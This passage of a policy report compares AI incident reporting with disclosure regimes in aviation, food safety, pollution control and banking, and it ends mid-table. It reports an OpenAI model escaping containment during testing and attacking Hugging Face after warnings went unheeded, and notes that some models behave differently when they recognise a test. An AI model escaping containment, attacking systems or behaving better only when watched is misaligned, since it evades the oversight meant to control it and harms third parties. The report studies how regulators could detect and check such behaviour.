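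When totals appear, they will be hard to interpret. OpenAI did not report the RubyGems attack to the AI Office, according to Bastians and Herbosch, and hasn't said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. If the EU's total for 2026 is low, companies may have had few incidents, noticed few, or decided that few met the definition. California's summary won't name companies, so readers won't be able to tell a vigilant company from a negligent one.

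Unofficial counts have a different problem. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that builds its entries from news coverage. At least three of them appear to describe the Hugging Face case:

- *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), from July, covers the attack itself.
- *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), from August, combines it with escapes by Meta's and Anthropic's models and adds an investigation by Alabama.
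- *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face* (2026), also from August, attributes it to a trial of a new mode for OpenAI's coding agent.

So the same event could add three to one count, one to another and nothing to California's. A legislator who compared these totals across years or countries would mostly be comparing definitions of an incident, even though none of the totals is exactly wrong. OpenAI has said that the industry has no established standard for disclosing such behaviour, according to PYMNTS, a business news site.

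### What near misses taught aviation

These problems are good reasons not to use incident totals as a safety score, but much weaker reasons to stop collecting reports. An account of one event can be useful even when nobody knows how many similar events occurred.

In 1974, a TWA flight approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines. An incident count would have included the near miss as one harmless event among millions of flights, while a description of the confusing chart and instruction, shared with other airlines, could have prevented the TWA crash.

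The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) created the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send in confidential accounts of what went wrong. NASA runs the system, so reports don't go to the agency that punishes pilots, and NASA's analysts remove names before sharing anything. Someone who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA warns users not to infer how common a problem is from the number of reports, because reporting is voluntary.

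Bastians and Herbosch suggest a similar "safe harbor" for AI, which would protect companies from sanctions for incidents they report. A softer version would have the AI Office treat companies that report everything as acting in good faith. Such protection might have encouraged OpenAI to report the RubyGems attack. But there are only a few frontier developers, so readers could often guess which company an anonymous report came from. Companies also have more to lose commercially than pilots. And a generous safe harbor could excuse a company that keeps reporting the same failure without fixing it.

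LawAI wants California to require reports of specific events, such as a cyberattack by a model or the theft of unreleased weights, whether or not anyone is hurt. It would also require near-miss reports and reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that a company couldn't lower its count by failing to look for them. LawAI points out that a developer in California currently has to say only when the incident happened, why it is reportable and whether the model was in internal use, and describe it briefly. A report on the July incident could have met that standard without mentioning the three earlier warnings.

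Long accounts need checking too. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade group for small technology firms, has pointed out that almost everything known about the case comes from OpenAI, the company responsible. OpenAI let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, assess how its models behaved. LawAI's proposal would go further by letting the state compel records and testimony, bring in experts and publish the findings. Such work takes staff, and the EU's evaluation unit had only 36 people when its powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

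The July incident also exposed a gap in what companies disclose about their methods. Descriptions of dangerous-capability tests, like STREAM's 28 criteria for reporting them, usually focus on whether the result is accurate. After the Hugging Face incident, a regulator would also want to know how a company isolates a model during a test, who monitors it, and which kinds of alert require staff to stop the test.

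## Evidence from food safety regulation

The Hugging Face incident left open who should watch a risky process and which warnings should stop it. Since the 1990s, a system called hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP) has required many American food companies to answer similar questions in writing. Coglianese and Crum cite a fall in illness after the adoption of HACCP rules as evidence that management-based regulation can reduce risk, but they add that good results are "never guaranteed".

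### A hazard plan for apple juice

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires most juice makers to follow HACCP. For an apple juice maker, the seven steps in FDA's *Juice Hazard Analysis Critical Control Point Hazards and Controls Guidance* (2004) would be roughly as follows.

1. **Find the hazards.** The company lists whatever is reasonably likely to make its customers ill. Apples that have touched animal droppings, for example, can carry *E. coli* O157:H7, a dangerous strain of bacteria.
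2. **Choose the control points.** These are the steps where control is essential. Here the main one is the pasteuriser, which heats the juice.
3. **Set limits.** For acidic apple juice, the FDA recommends at least 160°F for six seconds, or hotter for less time, according to Penn State University's *FDA Recommended Pasteurization Time/Temperatures* (2010).
4. **Monitor.** Instruments record the temperature and how fast the juice flows, which determines how long it stays hot.
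5. **Correct.** If the temperature drops to 155°F, staff hold back the affected juice, treat it again or destroy it, and repair the fault.
6. **Verify.** Trained staff check the thermometer, review the records and reassess the whole plan at least once a year.
7. **Keep records.** FDA inspectors can read and copy them.

FDA's rule *Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HAACP)* (2001) argues that an inspection shows conditions on only one day, while several weeks of records may show a temperature slowly drifting down. This is a good argument for giving regulators access to a company's methods, but it doesn't require making those methods public. Juice makers show their plans to inspectors but not to customers.

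The juice rule requires a measurable result as well as a plan. Companies can choose their treatment, but it must cut the number of the most resistant dangerous microbes likely to be in the juice by a factor of 100,000, which microbiologists call a 5-log reduction. About ten in every million of these microbes would survive.

Most juice companies have to treat the juice itself, but citrus processors may rely on treating the surface of the fruit. If they do, they must also regularly test their juice for ordinary *E. coli*, whose presence may mean the treatment failed. The rule therefore adds a check on the result when the method is less certain to work.

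### Fewer illnesses from juice

Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP*, estimated that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year. Using national outbreak data from 1998 to 2008, they compared the change in illnesses from juice with the change in a group that the rule didn't affect (a method called difference-in-differences), so as not to attribute a general improvement in food safety to the rule.

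The narrow range of 462 to 508 isn't a confidence interval, so it doesn't show how much of the fall could be due to chance. Juice outbreaks are also few and uneven. In 1999, unpasteurised orange juice from one company caused more than 200 confirmed cases, and a few years like that before the rule would make any later period look better, even if the rule had no effect.

A study of eggs by the same economists gives another reason for caution. Minor and Parrett (2016), in *A retrospective review of the economic impact*, applied the same method to the same years and credited an FDA egg rule with preventing 308 to 434 *Salmonella* illnesses a year. But the FDA proposed that rule in 2004 and didn't finalise it until 2009, after the data ended. Egg producers may have acted early, or the method may have picked up some other improvement, in which case the juice estimate could have the same flaw.

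Even if the juice estimate is right, the benefit may not have come from the planning. Before the rule, companies could sell untreated juice with a warning label. Afterwards, only shops selling directly to consumers could do so. The Mercatus Center's *Federal Regulation of Food Safety* argues, "The solution was not HACCP, it was pasteurization." That probably goes too far, because pasteurisation fails if the equipment runs too cool and no one notices. But the juice study can't separate the benefit of the plans from the benefit of compulsory treatment.

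### The 1996 meat rule

In January 1993, undercooked hamburgers from Jack in the Box restaurants made more than 500 people ill and killed four, according to the Economic Research Service of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). Three years later, the USDA issued a rule requiring meat and poultry plants to have hazard analysis and critical control point (HACCP) plans. The rule also limited how often most slaughter and ground-meat plants could test positive for *Salmonella*, so it regulated both methods and outcomes.

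A chicken plant passed if no more than 12 of 51 birds tested positive. The USDA chose this limit so that a plant with the industry's usual level of contamination, about 20%, would pass 80% of the time. A plant where 30% of birds were contaminated would pass about one time in five. The USDA took stronger action only after three failures in a row, and such a plant had about a 51% chance (0.8³) of failing all three times.

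Michael Williams and Eric Ebel, who worked at the USDA's inspection agency, made the most direct estimate of the rule's effect. They estimated that chicken caused about 190,000 fewer Salmonella cases in 2000 than in 1995, as Food Safety News reported in *HACCP Credited for Reducing Salmonella Cases from Chicken* (2012). Using a model, they also estimated that the share of contaminated chickens fell 56% over those years, but only another 13% by 2007, according to the NCC Washington Report (2012), an industry newsletter.

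Hospital records are less encouraging. In *Geographic variations and temporal trends of Salmonella-associated hospitalization in the U.S. elderly*, Chui, Webb and colleagues (2009) analysed 27,790 hospital stays between 1991 and 2004. They expected *Salmonella* cases to fall faster after the rule took effect in 1997. Nationally, the rate fell by about 5% a year both before and after, with no statistically significant difference between the two trends (p = 0.92). The decline sped up in the Pacific states but stopped in Alabama, Kentucky, Mississippi and Tennessee.

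The two findings are compatible. Williams and Ebel looked only at illnesses from chicken, while the hospital records include *Salmonella* from eggs, vegetables and other sources, which could hide a fall in illnesses from chicken. But the hospital records also show that infections were already falling before 1997, so some of the improvement might have happened without the rule. Neither study had an unregulated group of plants for comparison or can separate the effect of the plans from that of the *Salmonella* limits.

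### Why the USDA couldn't close Supreme Beef

The USDA soon found that it could do little about a bad test result. Supreme Beef Processors, a Texas company, made ground beef from meat bought from other plants. Its beef repeatedly exceeded the *Salmonella* limit of 7.5% of samples. In 1999 the company promised to meet the limit within 180 days but didn't explain how, according to the court opinion in *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. v. U.S. Dept. of Agriculture*, reproduced by the Animal Legal & Historical Center. The USDA decided to withdraw its inspectors, which would have closed the plant because companies can't legally sell uninspected meat. Supreme Beef sued on the day the inspectors were due to leave.

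In December 2001 a federal appeals court ruled for the company in *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. v. United States Department of Agriculture*. Higginbotham's opinion (2001) depended on the wording of the Federal Meat Inspection Act, which lets the USDA act against meat that a company prepares, packs or holds in insanitary conditions. The court held that this power didn't cover contamination already in the meat when it reached the plant (CIDRAP News, *Appeals court invalidates USDA's Salmonella standard for meat*, 2001). According to the Dallas Observer's *Sour Victory*, the plant was clean by most accounts, and the USDA had approved the meat that the company bought.

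The court also held that *Salmonella* doesn't make raw beef "injurious to health" in the legal sense, since normal cooking kills it. The tests may still have been accurate, but they measured the product leaving the plant, and the law covered conditions inside it. Congress could have given the USDA the power to close plants over test results, but the 1996 rule couldn't create that power.

### Naming plants with poor results

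The USDA could still publish results. By 2005 it had a reason to, because the share of chicken samples testing positive had risen from 9% to 14% in five years. Ollinger and Bovay, in *Producer Response to Public Disclosure of Food-Safety Information*, attribute the increase to the weak standard. The USDA would tighten the standard only if contamination fell across the industry, so plants without demanding customers had little reason to do better than it required.

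In 2006 the USDA sorted plants into three categories. The best had no more than six positive samples out of 51, and the worst had more than the permitted 12. The agency warned that unless 90% of the industry reached the top category, it would favour naming the plants outside it. In 2008 it began publishing the names of chicken plants in the lower two categories.

Ollinger and Bovay studied 185 chicken plants from 2000 to 2010. The share of positive samples fell by 6 to 10 percentage points after the 2006 warning, and by another 3 to 5 after publication began. The threat of publication therefore seems to have reduced positive samples more than publication itself did, perhaps because most plants improved before the USDA could name them.

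Plants with the worst early records showed no significant further improvement after publication began in 2008, possibly because their customers cared more about price. These plants had improved earlier, when the USDA announced closer supervision in 2004.

The policy covered every federally inspected chicken plant, so there was no control group. Pork and ground-beef plants faced the new categories but not the threat of being named, and they showed no similar effect. Ollinger and Bovay consider this comparison only suggestive, because contamination was already trending differently in those industries.

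In a related analysis of a longer period, the USDA Economic Research Service found that the share of chicken samples testing positive fell from about 14% to 2% between 2006 and 2014. Three-quarters of that fall coincided with the publication policy and a stricter limit of five positives in 51 samples, which applied from 2011.

Some of that fall may not have been real. Plants spray or dip chickens in germ-killing chemicals, and residues can drip into the sample and kill the *Salmonella* before a laboratory looks for it. A plant's results could therefore understate contamination even if it intended no deception. In 2016 the USDA switched to a sample-collection liquid designed to neutralise these residues.

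It is also unclear how much people's health improved. WATTAgNet's *New Salmonella, Campylobacter performance standards for poultry lack scientific foundation*, from the poultry trade press, objects that *Salmonella* in chicken fell sharply from 2005 to 2010 without a significant change in human cases. The USDA's inspection agency replied that more illness from another food could have hidden the benefit, according to WATTAgNet's *Will tougher Salmonella standards for poultry reduce human illness*. The reply is reasonable, but it means total illness figures can't confirm that the policy worked.

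The test is partly to blame, because a chicken counts as positive whether it carries a trace of a mild strain or a lot of a dangerous one. In August 2024 the USDA proposed to ban the sale of raw poultry that contained both a high level of *Salmonella* and at least one of the strains most likely to cause illness. It withdrew the proposal in April 2025, leaving the older standards in place. Under those standards the agency publishes each plant's category, but it can't close a plant just for failing. The main exception is raw breaded, stuffed chicken, which a 2024 decision made illegal to sell if it contains a small amount of *Salmonella*. The USDA later postponed the testing that would enforce that decision.

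Publishing chicken test results is still better evidence for disclosure than either HACCP rule, because it changed what buyers knew without requiring new equipment or procedures. The published information was about outcomes. USDA inspectors oversaw the testing, so plants couldn't choose which results to report.

### High marks before two outbreaks

Food companies also hire private auditors to inspect their factories and records, often because a customer requires it. In March 2008 an auditor rated a Georgia plant of the Peanut Corporation of America "superior". Later that year, *Salmonella* in the company's peanut products started an outbreak that sickened more than 700 people and killed nine.

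The Peanut Corporation paid for the audit of its plant and knew the auditor was coming. The auditor had less than a day to inspect all of it, specialised in fresh produce, and didn't know that peanuts were prone to *Salmonella*. He wasn't required to test for it. The company had shipped products after its own tests found *Salmonella*, and had sent customers false laboratory certificates. In 2015 a judge sentenced the company's former chief executive, Stewart Parnell, to 28 years in prison.

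Nestlé had sent its own staff to inspect Peanut Corporation plants some years earlier and decided not to buy from them. Its inspectors worked for the company that would suffer if the peanuts were bad. One example can't show that payment made the difference, but economists have run experiments on how auditors' pay affects pollution audits.

The second case involved Jensen Farms, a cantaloupe grower in Colorado. In July 2011 an auditor, again paid by the company being audited, gave its packing operation 96% and another "superior" rating. Within a week, people began falling ill with *Listeria*, and 33 eventually died.

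The auditor noted on the front page of his report that the farm washed its melons without disinfectant in the water, which was one of the main problems. The audit scheme didn't require disinfectant, so the farm still scored 96%. A reader who knew about melons might have noticed the warning on the first page, but couldn't have learned of it from the score alone.

### Recorded problems at Boar's Head

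The audits at both companies were brief and private. At a Boar's Head meat plant in Jarratt, Virginia, government inspectors were present regularly and recorded 69 violations in the year before the plant closed. They described mould, insects, dripping water and old meat residue on equipment. A review in 2022 had already found major deficiencies, but the USDA let the plant keep operating.

In 2024, *Listeria* in liverwurst from the Boar's Head plant in Jarratt, Virginia, made 61 people ill and killed ten of them. The USDA suspended production at the end of July, after investigators had linked the plant to the outbreak. The public learned of the violations inspectors had recorded there only in August, when CBS News obtained the records through a freedom-of-information request.

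More disclosure to the regulator would have done little good here, because the regulator's own inspectors had written the reports. Unlike Supreme Beef, the plant had sanitation problems of its own, so the USDA had the legal power to act earlier. A rule that automatically stops production after a certain number of repeated violations might have helped. Publishing the reports might also have helped, because supermarkets could then have stopped buying the meat.

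### What carries over to AI

The argument for records applies to AI with little change. A regulator would learn more from a log of every alert during a company's tests, and what staff did about each one, than from a visit or a summary. OpenAI's log for June and July 2026 would have shown several warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. But the Boar's Head case suggests that the log should come with rules about when someone must stop the work.

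A version of the Supreme Beef problem could arise in AI. Many companies build products on models that others trained, and a dangerous ability may come from the original model. A law that penalises companies for bad test results should therefore specify whether the original developer or the company selling the product is responsible.

The limits in a juice plan are harder to copy in AI oversight. A scientist can put a known number of bacteria into juice, heat it and count the survivors, so the limit of six seconds at 160°F is based on measurement. Nobody has measured how much a given score on a virology benchmark changes the risk of a biological attack.

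Juice makers can also target the most resistant microbe and expect the treatment to kill the weaker ones. Developers can't rank jailbreaks this way, because a model that resists the most sophisticated known attack may still fail against a simple new one. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, which bacteria don't do when an inspector takes a sample.

The USDA's chicken results were useful because the agency tested many plants in much the same way and the plants' customers could buy elsewhere. A government body could imitate this by running the same jailbreak tests on every frontier model and publishing the results. It would need to replace the attacks often, since developers would train their models to resist the old ones.

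## Evidence from environmental regulation

Pollution regulators have often had less control over testing than the USDA had over its chicken samples. They have relied on figures that polluters supplied and on tests whose timing or procedure the polluters knew in advance. Economists know a lot about how polluters responded, because they can measure actual emissions with satellites, sensors on cars and second visits to factories.

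### Plans that factories could leave in a drawer

Massachusetts passed its Toxics Use Reduction Act in 1989. As Coglianese and Nash describe it, the state tried to cut the risks from toxic chemicals without setting emissions limits or requiring pollution-control equipment. A factory that uses large amounts of a listed chemical must write a plan that shows where it uses the chemical and how much becomes waste, identifies ways to use less, and estimates what each would cost or save. A state-certified planner must approve the plan, and the factory must update it every two years but doesn't have to carry it out.

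Suppose a workshop cleans metal parts with a toxic solvent. While writing its plan, it finds that a water-based cleaner would cost $20,000 to install and save $8,000 a year in solvent and waste disposal. It will probably switch. If the saving were only $500 a year, it would probably keep the solvent, which would be legal. Legislators were therefore relying on the case in Coglianese and Lazer's model where requiring firms to plan is enough, because the firm sees a benefit in acting on what it finds.

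*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) is the main test of whether requiring factories to plan for pollution reduction leads them to pollute less. It uses data on just over 31,000 factories to compare changes in fourteen states that adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals with changes elsewhere. Factories under the laws cut their toxic releases by more, and were more likely to change their processes to produce less pollution. The extra reduction was roughly 30%, a large effect for laws that don't require any reduction, and it lasted for about six years after a state adopted its law. The effect may have faded because factories made the cheap changes first.

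The study's main weakness is that factories supplied the release figures themselves, and the planning laws may have changed how they reported. Consistent underreporting wouldn't distort the comparison, because if every factory in the country reported half of its true releases, the percentage changes would still be right. But a factory that has just studied its chemicals may discover releases it had never counted, so its figures rise although its pollution hasn't. A factory that expects closer attention may instead choose lower estimates. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* argues that better monitoring could push reported releases up or down, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports.

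Reporting thresholds can also exaggerate the fall in releases. A factory has to report a solvent only if it uses more than 10,000 pounds a year. If it cuts its use from 10,100 pounds to 9,900, it stops reporting, and releases that have barely changed disappear from the data. Bennear later estimated that this could explain up to 40% of the fall in reported releases in Massachusetts. Factories in the states that passed planning laws may also have been under more pressure to clean up anyway.

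*The Impact of Pollution Prevention* examines projects that factories carried out, rather than their plans. It compares a factory's releases of the targeted chemical with its releases of other chemicals and with other factories' releases of the same chemical. The average project cut releases of the targeted chemical by 9% to 16% in the first year. Changing raw materials reduced releases substantially, while better inventory control had no detectable effect. These figures also come from factories' own reports, but they suggest that the content of a plan matters. If a law only requires checking that a plan exists, regulators can't tell whether the plan calls for new raw materials or better inventory control.

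Coglianese and Crum cite Bennear's result in support of management-based rules for AI. It supports them more directly than the food studies do, because the laws she studied required planning without also requiring a treatment like pasteurisation. But it provides little evidence about public disclosure, since the Massachusetts plans were confidential.

### The Toxics Release Inventory

Bennear's figures came from the Toxics Release Inventory, one of the best-known experiments in disclosing outcomes. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. American factories have to tell the public each year how many pounds of each listed chemical they released into the air, water and land, but Congress set no limit on the amounts. Reported releases fell by 46% in 11 years, and many people credited the publicity.

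Factories can report reasonable estimates to the inventory instead of measuring their releases. In the first five years of the inventory, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made more than 3,200 inspections and fined 683 facilities for not reporting at all, which is much easier to prove than reporting the wrong number.

De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the air emissions that factories reported with the concentrations that EPA monitors measured. Factories had reported large drops, but the monitors didn't always show similar ones. The reports could still have been accurate, because a monitor also picks up pollution from traffic and other factories, and the wind may carry a plant's emissions away from it.

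The study therefore also checked the first digits of the reported emissions. In many sets of numbers that range from very small to very large, the first digit is d with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/d), a pattern called Benford's law. About 30% of the numbers start with 1, and fewer than 5% start with 9. If measured concentrations of a chemical follow a pattern like this, honest reports of emissions should too. The reports for lead and nitric acid, which the government regulated heavily, didn't fit. People who make up numbers tend to get the digits wrong, but so do people who round an honest guess to 500 pounds, so a poor fit can be evidence of careless measurement but doesn't prove that anyone lied.

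Mistakes also make factories look worse than they are. A ProPublica reporter investigated an apparent hot spot of cancer-causing air in Portland and found that the hot spot shown in the inventory wasn't real. According to the EPA's *TRI Data Quality*, agency staff check some reports by calling facilities that report the biggest changes from the year before, the largest releases to air or water, or suspiciously low air releases of chemicals that evaporate easily. These calls are more likely to catch a misplaced decimal point than a factory that understates its emissions by the same 20% every year.

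A regulator collecting jailbreak rates from AI companies could make the same kind of call, and would miss the same things. Factories do report to the inventory whether each figure came from monitoring or from an estimate, so each outcome comes with a small amount of method disclosure.

### Cars that recognised the test

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had put software in about 11 million diesel cars to cheat emissions tests. In a laboratory test, the car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds, and the steering wheel hardly moves. The software, which engineers call a defeat device, detected these conditions and turned the emission controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

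Volkswagen's diesel cars had passed every official emissions test. Researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable measuring equipment to some of these cars, drove them, and found that they emitted more on the road than in the tests. The researchers didn't know why, and Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year before it admitted cheating.

Volkswagen's software was an extreme case of a common problem. Road tests around 2014 found that new European diesel cars emitted about seven times the legal limit on average. The official test involved gentle driving in a warm laboratory, so manufacturers could pass it by designing engines that were clean under those conditions, without needing software to detect the test. Some cars reduced their exhaust treatment in cool weather, which the manufacturers said was necessary to protect the engine.

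The European Union responded with two changes, one of which was a better test of the outcome. Since 2017, new models have had to pass a test on real roads as well as one in the laboratory. Temperature, traffic and driving style vary on the road, which makes the test harder to recognise or design for. However, cars were allowed to emit more on the road than in the laboratory. The road limit was at first 2.1 times the laboratory limit, or 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre instead of 80, and later fell to 1.43 times.

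The other change required manufacturers to disclose their methods. Under rules adopted in 2016, they have to tell the approval authority when and why an engine changes the way it controls emissions. The authority keeps this information confidential.

Disclosure alone probably wouldn't have stopped Volkswagen, because a manufacturer willing to cheat on a test may also lie about its software. But disclosure makes testing more useful. An official who reads that a car treats its exhaust less below 15°C knows to test it on a cold day. If the manufacturer leaves that out and a cold-day test reveals it, the company will have a harder time claiming an honest mistake. Diesel cars approved under the new system had much lower emissions in later roadside measurements, but the road test and the disclosure rule came too close together to tell how much each contributed.

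### Cleaner air on monitored days

*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) found subtler gaming of American air quality monitoring. The EPA uses monitors to decide whether counties meet federal limits on fine particles. Counties that exceed the limits can face stricter rules for factories and lose federal highway money. Because more frequent sampling costs more, many monitors take a sample only once every six days, and the EPA publishes the sampling schedule in advance.

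Zou used satellite images to estimate particle pollution around 1,193 of these sites from 2001 to 2013, including on days when the monitors were off. Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days than on monitored ones. The difference is small, but it is hard to explain unless people were responding to the monitoring schedule, because a six-day cycle doesn't match the working week or any natural weather pattern.

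Several checks support this explanation. Zou found no gap around sites that sampled every day or around monitors for pollutants without a federal limit. When a site closed, pollution rose on the days that had been monitored, so the gap nearby disappeared even though the sampling calendar still existed. This suggests that polluters had been reducing their emissions on monitored days, not simply moving them to the next day.

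The gap was also largest when low readings were most useful. It exceeded 7% if the previous month's pollution had been above the federal annual limit, and was close to zero when the air had recently been clean. Local governments probably contributed to the gap. In records from 346 cities and other areas, officials were about 10% more likely to issue a public air-quality warning, which asks people to drive less and save energy, on a day when the monitors were running. Zou estimates that monitoring influenced only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings, so they can't explain most of the gap, but they show that public bodies timed their efforts to suit the monitoring schedule.

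Daily sampling would reduce the problem. The EPA estimated that it cost about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for sampling every sixth day. The less frequent schedule saved about $12 million a year nationwide. At sites that sampled every third day, Zou found a gap of less than 0.3%, which was too small to distinguish from chance.

Some local governments may have gone further and switched monitors off. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) checked whether monitors stopped working on days when the same governments had forecast bad air. A monitor in Jersey City took about a third fewer readings on those days. The same test on more than 1,300 monitors found clusters with similar behaviour in 14 metropolitan areas. Most areas showed no such pattern, but those that did would have looked cleaner than they were without anyone falsifying a reading.

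### Publishing the regulator's test and publishing the company's

Regulators had disclosed the methods that Volkswagen and the cities exploited to look cleaner. Volkswagen knew how the laboratory test worked, and the cities knew the sampling calendar. Opponents of method disclosure might cite these cases as evidence, but the regulators received no such disclosure in return. Volkswagen could learn from the official procedure what its cars had to recognise, while its own software remained unknown to regulators.

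The same distinction applies to AI. If a government publishes the exact prompts in its jailbreak test, developers can train on them and score well without becoming more resistant to other jailbreaks. A developer that discloses its own test prompts to the government gains no advantage in the government's test, and the government can see which attacks the developer didn't try and add them to its test.

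A regulator that relies entirely on the company's tests loses this protection, because the company then designs the tests it must pass. Companies have a fair claim to know the standard they must meet, but a regulator can publish the limit, the kind of test and the chance of a check while keeping the particular questions or dates secret. If the EPA had kept sampling on one day in six but chosen the days at random and kept them secret, monitoring would have cost about the same, and a city could no longer have improved its record by reducing pollution only on the 61 sampling days each year.

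### Paying auditors to tell the truth in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when companies stop choosing and paying the people who check them. From 1996, the state required many of its more polluting factories to hire an outside auditor each year. The auditor visited three times, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the state pollution regulator. The system was strict on paper, since the regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports and cut off a factory's electricity and water.

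In practice, a factory could hire whichever auditor gave it the best report for the lowest price. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors probably never took the readings they reported.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which the researchers worked with the regulator to change this for two years. They randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions to a new system with four parts.

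- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly and make a small profit.
- Engineering colleges went back to the plants without warning and repeated 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

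Towards the end of the study, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, whose auditors didn't expect it. This let the researchers compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Dust readings that auditors reported as just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
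| Dust readings that really were just under it | 19% | 14% |

Here "just under" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Auditors seem to have preferred this range because it showed compliance without looking too good. Under the old system, they reported that 93% of plants met the dust limit, but the repeat visits found 59% over it. The new system made auditors much more honest, though the 39% in the table shows that some were still inventing results.

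Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more pollution at the plants where they were independent, so the reform didn't work by attracting better auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This fits the way the regulator used its powers, which left plants near the limit with little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it exceeded the limit by less than 50%.

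The pollution result is less certain than the result on honesty. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the measured effect, and when Duflo and colleagues capped the extreme readings, the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14. They argue against the cap because those plants had long records of high pollution. They also introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment can't show which one mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Fixed fees without checks would probably have done little, because auditors could have kept the money and continued to invent numbers.

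Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. After the study, Gujarat adopted random assignment and double-checking across its audit system (J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*) and a fixed fee (3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*). National rules from August 2025 also include random assignment (Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*). However, Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in authority and transparency could still undermine the auditors' credibility.

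Random assignment can also fail if the company and the auditor can do other business together. In China, outside firms run cities' air-quality monitors, and the cities don't choose which firm they get. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 paper, reports a clear drop in air pollution around the time cities signed other contracts with the firm running their monitors. Officials young enough for promotion signed more of these contracts after the reform, while those aged 58 and older did not. The cities appear to have used the contracts to get more lenient monitoring. An AI auditor that hoped to sell consulting or software to the developer would have a similar conflict of interest, even if a regulator had assigned it and paid for the audit.

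### How far AI regulators could copy this

The pollution cases show that outcome figures are easy to game when the polluter produces them, pays for them or knows when the measurements will happen, but they don't show that disclosures about methods are harder to game. The Gujarat auditors' reports described visits and measurements as well as results, and some of those measurements probably never took place. Honest reporting in Gujarat came from independent auditors and repeated measurements, and a regulator could use similar checks whether it requires disclosure of methods or outcomes.

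Repeating a measurement is sometimes easier in AI than in environmental regulation. A regulator with access to a model can rerun a benchmark in hours, whereas testing a chimney's emissions can require someone to climb it. A study in which novices spend weeks on laboratory tasks can't be repeated that quickly. Researchers in West Virginia could borrow a Volkswagen and measure its emissions on the road, and outsiders can similarly test a released chatbot by attacking it. But outsiders can't get access to a model that only the developer's staff use, and they can't measure it remotely, as satellites can measure some emissions.

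Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that recognised the test, so the company could have disclosed it and investigators could find it. An AI model may learn to behave better in tests without its developer intending it. Europe requires manufacturers to explain when their engines change behaviour, but a similar rule for AI would produce only a partial explanation if the developer didn't know when its model behaved differently. The European road test is a better precedent for AI, and its equivalent would be records of real use.

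Bennear's study is the best evidence so far that requiring firms to plan can reduce harm without requiring them to act on the plans. But the factories she studied could often save money by using fewer chemicals. An AI developer that finds a dangerous capability usually faces a costly delay instead, so its situation is closer to that of the dirtiest plants in Gujarat. Those plants cleaned up when the regulator had accurate information about their pollution and was willing to cut off their electricity. The current American state AI laws give agencies no comparable power over a dangerous model.

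## Evidence from financial regulation

Bank supervisors have far more power over methods than the American state AI laws give any agency. They can read a bank's internal documents, reject its way of measuring risk and order it to hold more capital, the shareholder funding that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. Even so, they let large banks measure many of their own risks, much as governments let AI developers test their own models. If supervisors who study and approve a bank's method still get misleading figures, an agency that reads only a summary of an AI developer's testing method is unlikely to do better.

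### How Basel II let banks calculate their own requirements

The Basel agreements are international standards that countries write into their own banking laws. Under the first, from 1988, a bank sorted its assets into a few broad groups with fixed risk weights, and needed capital equal to 8% of the weighted total. A company loan had a weight of 100%, so lending €100 million to any company required €8 million. This rule was easy to check, but it ignored differences in risk between companies. Riskier companies pay more interest, and since loans to them required no more capital than loans to safer ones, banks had a reason to prefer them.

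Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks either keep the fixed weights or use their own models to estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year and put that estimate into a formula written by regulators. Under the formula's standard assumptions about the length of the loan and the loss after a default, a €100 million company loan would require roughly the following capital:

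| Estimated chance of default within a year | Required capital |
|---|---|
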